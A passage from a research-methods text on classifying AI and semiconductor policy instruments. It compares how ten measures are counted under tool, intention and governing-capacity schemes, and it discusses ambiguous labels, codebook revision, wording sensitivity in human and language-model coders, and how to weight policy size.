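Some records will still be ambiguous after review. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the result as a range, counting every ambiguous record first as a no and then as a yes. If the 4 disputed instruments in the earlier example were truly ambiguous, the share with a safety aim would be between 2% and 6%, assuming the undisputed labels are correct. That range is wide for such a rare label, but reporting only 4% would overstate the coders' precision.

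### Ten instruments under three schemes

Even when coders label each instrument the same way every time, their conclusion can depend on which classification scheme they used. A researcher can test for this by coding the same instruments under several schemes and comparing the totals. The table below illustrates this with ten instruments. Because the instruments differ widely, their totals aren't evidence of which policy types governments use most.

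The intention column follows the codebook by Juhász and colleagues. The last column uses the three governing capacities described by Sastry and colleagues and lists the main one first.

| Instrument | Tool | Industrial-policy intention | Governing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip licence for five countries | Licence | Other intention | Allocation; visibility, enforcement |
| US data-centre control | Licence | Other intention | Allocation; visibility, enforcement |
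| US licence for H200s sent to China, on January 2026 terms | Licence | Industrial policy (borderline) | Allocation; visibility, enforcement |
| US tariff on certain advanced chips | Tax | Industrial policy | Allocation |
| GlobalFoundries award | Grant | Industrial policy | Allocation |
| US tax credit for chip factories | Tax relief | Industrial policy | Allocation |
| Research time on EuroHPC supercomputers | Public provision | Industrial policy | Allocation |
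| EU duty to report serious incidents | Reporting duty | Other intention | Visibility |
| US duty to report large training runs (2023, revoked) | Reporting duty | Other intention | Visibility |
| China's registration duty for AI exports | Reporting duty, unless officials can refuse a filing | Other intention | Visibility |

The research time counts as industrial policy under the codebook's automatic rule for research support. The tariff counts as allocation because it falls mainly on chips bound for China.

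| Way of counting | Totals |
|---|---|
| Tool | 3 licences, 3 reporting duties, and 1 each of tax, grant, tax relief and public provision |
| Intention | 5 industrial policy, 5 other |
| Main capacity only | 7 allocation, 3 visibility, 0 enforcement |
| Every capacity | 7 allocation, 6 visibility, 3 enforcement |

People can summarise these ten measures differently without making a coding error. A journalist using the tool column could write that most of them are regulation, since six are licences or reporting duties. An economist using the intention column could write that half are industrial policy. Enforcement appears in three measures if every capacity is recorded, but in none if only the main capacity is.

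The schemes disagree mostly about the licences. Every scheme puts the three reporting duties in one group and the four measures that use money, taxes or public machines in another. Sorting by regulation groups the licences with the reporting duties, sorting by main capacity groups them with the subsidies, and sorting by intention splits them between the two. A finding that contrasts subsidies with reporting duties would therefore hold under any of these schemes, but a finding about "restrictions" or "industrial policy" might not.

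Borderline labels need the same check. If a coder classified the January licence policy as purely a security measure, the count for industrial policy would fall from five to four and no longer tie with other intentions. A study whose result depends on one such label should publish the result under both classifications.

### Signs of a failing scheme

A leftover category that keeps growing is the easiest problem to spot. Half the instruments in the illustration fall under "other intention", including two US security controls, two safety reporting duties and a Chinese rule against misuse. The fix, which Global Trade Alert used for its trade measures, is to write narrower labels and apply them to older records too. Here, the first new labels would be security and safety. If the older records aren't relabelled, the change in labels will look like a trend in policy.

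When coders disagree mostly about one label, the label is usually badly defined. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their 14 tasks with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions, so a team that revises its codebook should test its models again.

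If rewriting doesn't help, the team can merge the label with a neighbouring one or drop it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, kept only elements that researchers could assess without much discretion. That makes a scheme more reliable but can remove the most interesting question. For example, coders would agree closely on a chip policy database with no field for aims, but nobody could use it to study safety. It is usually better to keep that field and flag the disputed records.

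Some labels change when a government rewords its press release without changing the rule. A team can test for this by giving coders two versions of an announcement with the same legal duties, one of which omits the agency's mission statement and references to leadership. The tool and target labels should be the same for both versions, and the stated aim should change only if the new wording gives the measure a different purpose. If the labels change in any other way, coders are responding to tone. The team can then have coders label the tool and target from the legal text and cite a passage for each aim.

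This test is as necessary for language models as it is for people. When *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* asked general-purpose models to score the AI provisions of a US defence act, DeepSeek's model gave national security 38.75 out of 100 and both antitrust and civil rights zero. The paper found that such models tended to concentrate on a document's most prominent theme, which a press release can easily change. Nakamura and colleagues also found that small changes to a prompt altered most models' answers more often on texts that human coders had disagreed about, so varying the prompt is another way to find fragile labels.

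Simple counts can also give a minor notice the same weight as a multibillion-dollar grant. Suppose a government awards one chipmaker $8 billion and makes nine small changes to its export reporting rules. Its policy is 90% regulation by number of measures but entirely subsidy by money. Leaving out notices that create or change no duty helps somewhat, but all nine changes would still be counted because each one changes a reporting duty.

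It is better to record the size of each policy in a unit that suits it, such as money paid for a grant, the value of trade covered for an export control, or the number of companies bound by a reporting duty. Public spending can't be the common measure, because a licence requirement costs the treasury very little and may still block billions of dollars in sales. Researchers can then sort policies of each type into small, medium and large, and list the largest by name.

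Combining these units into one score for importance requires weights, which are hard to defend. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* makes testing requirements 25% of its safety score and whistleblower protections 10%, and acknowledges that other weights would give other results. The experts consulted for it found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. A study that uses weights should therefore also publish the unweighted counts and report whether the weights change the ranking of countries or tools.
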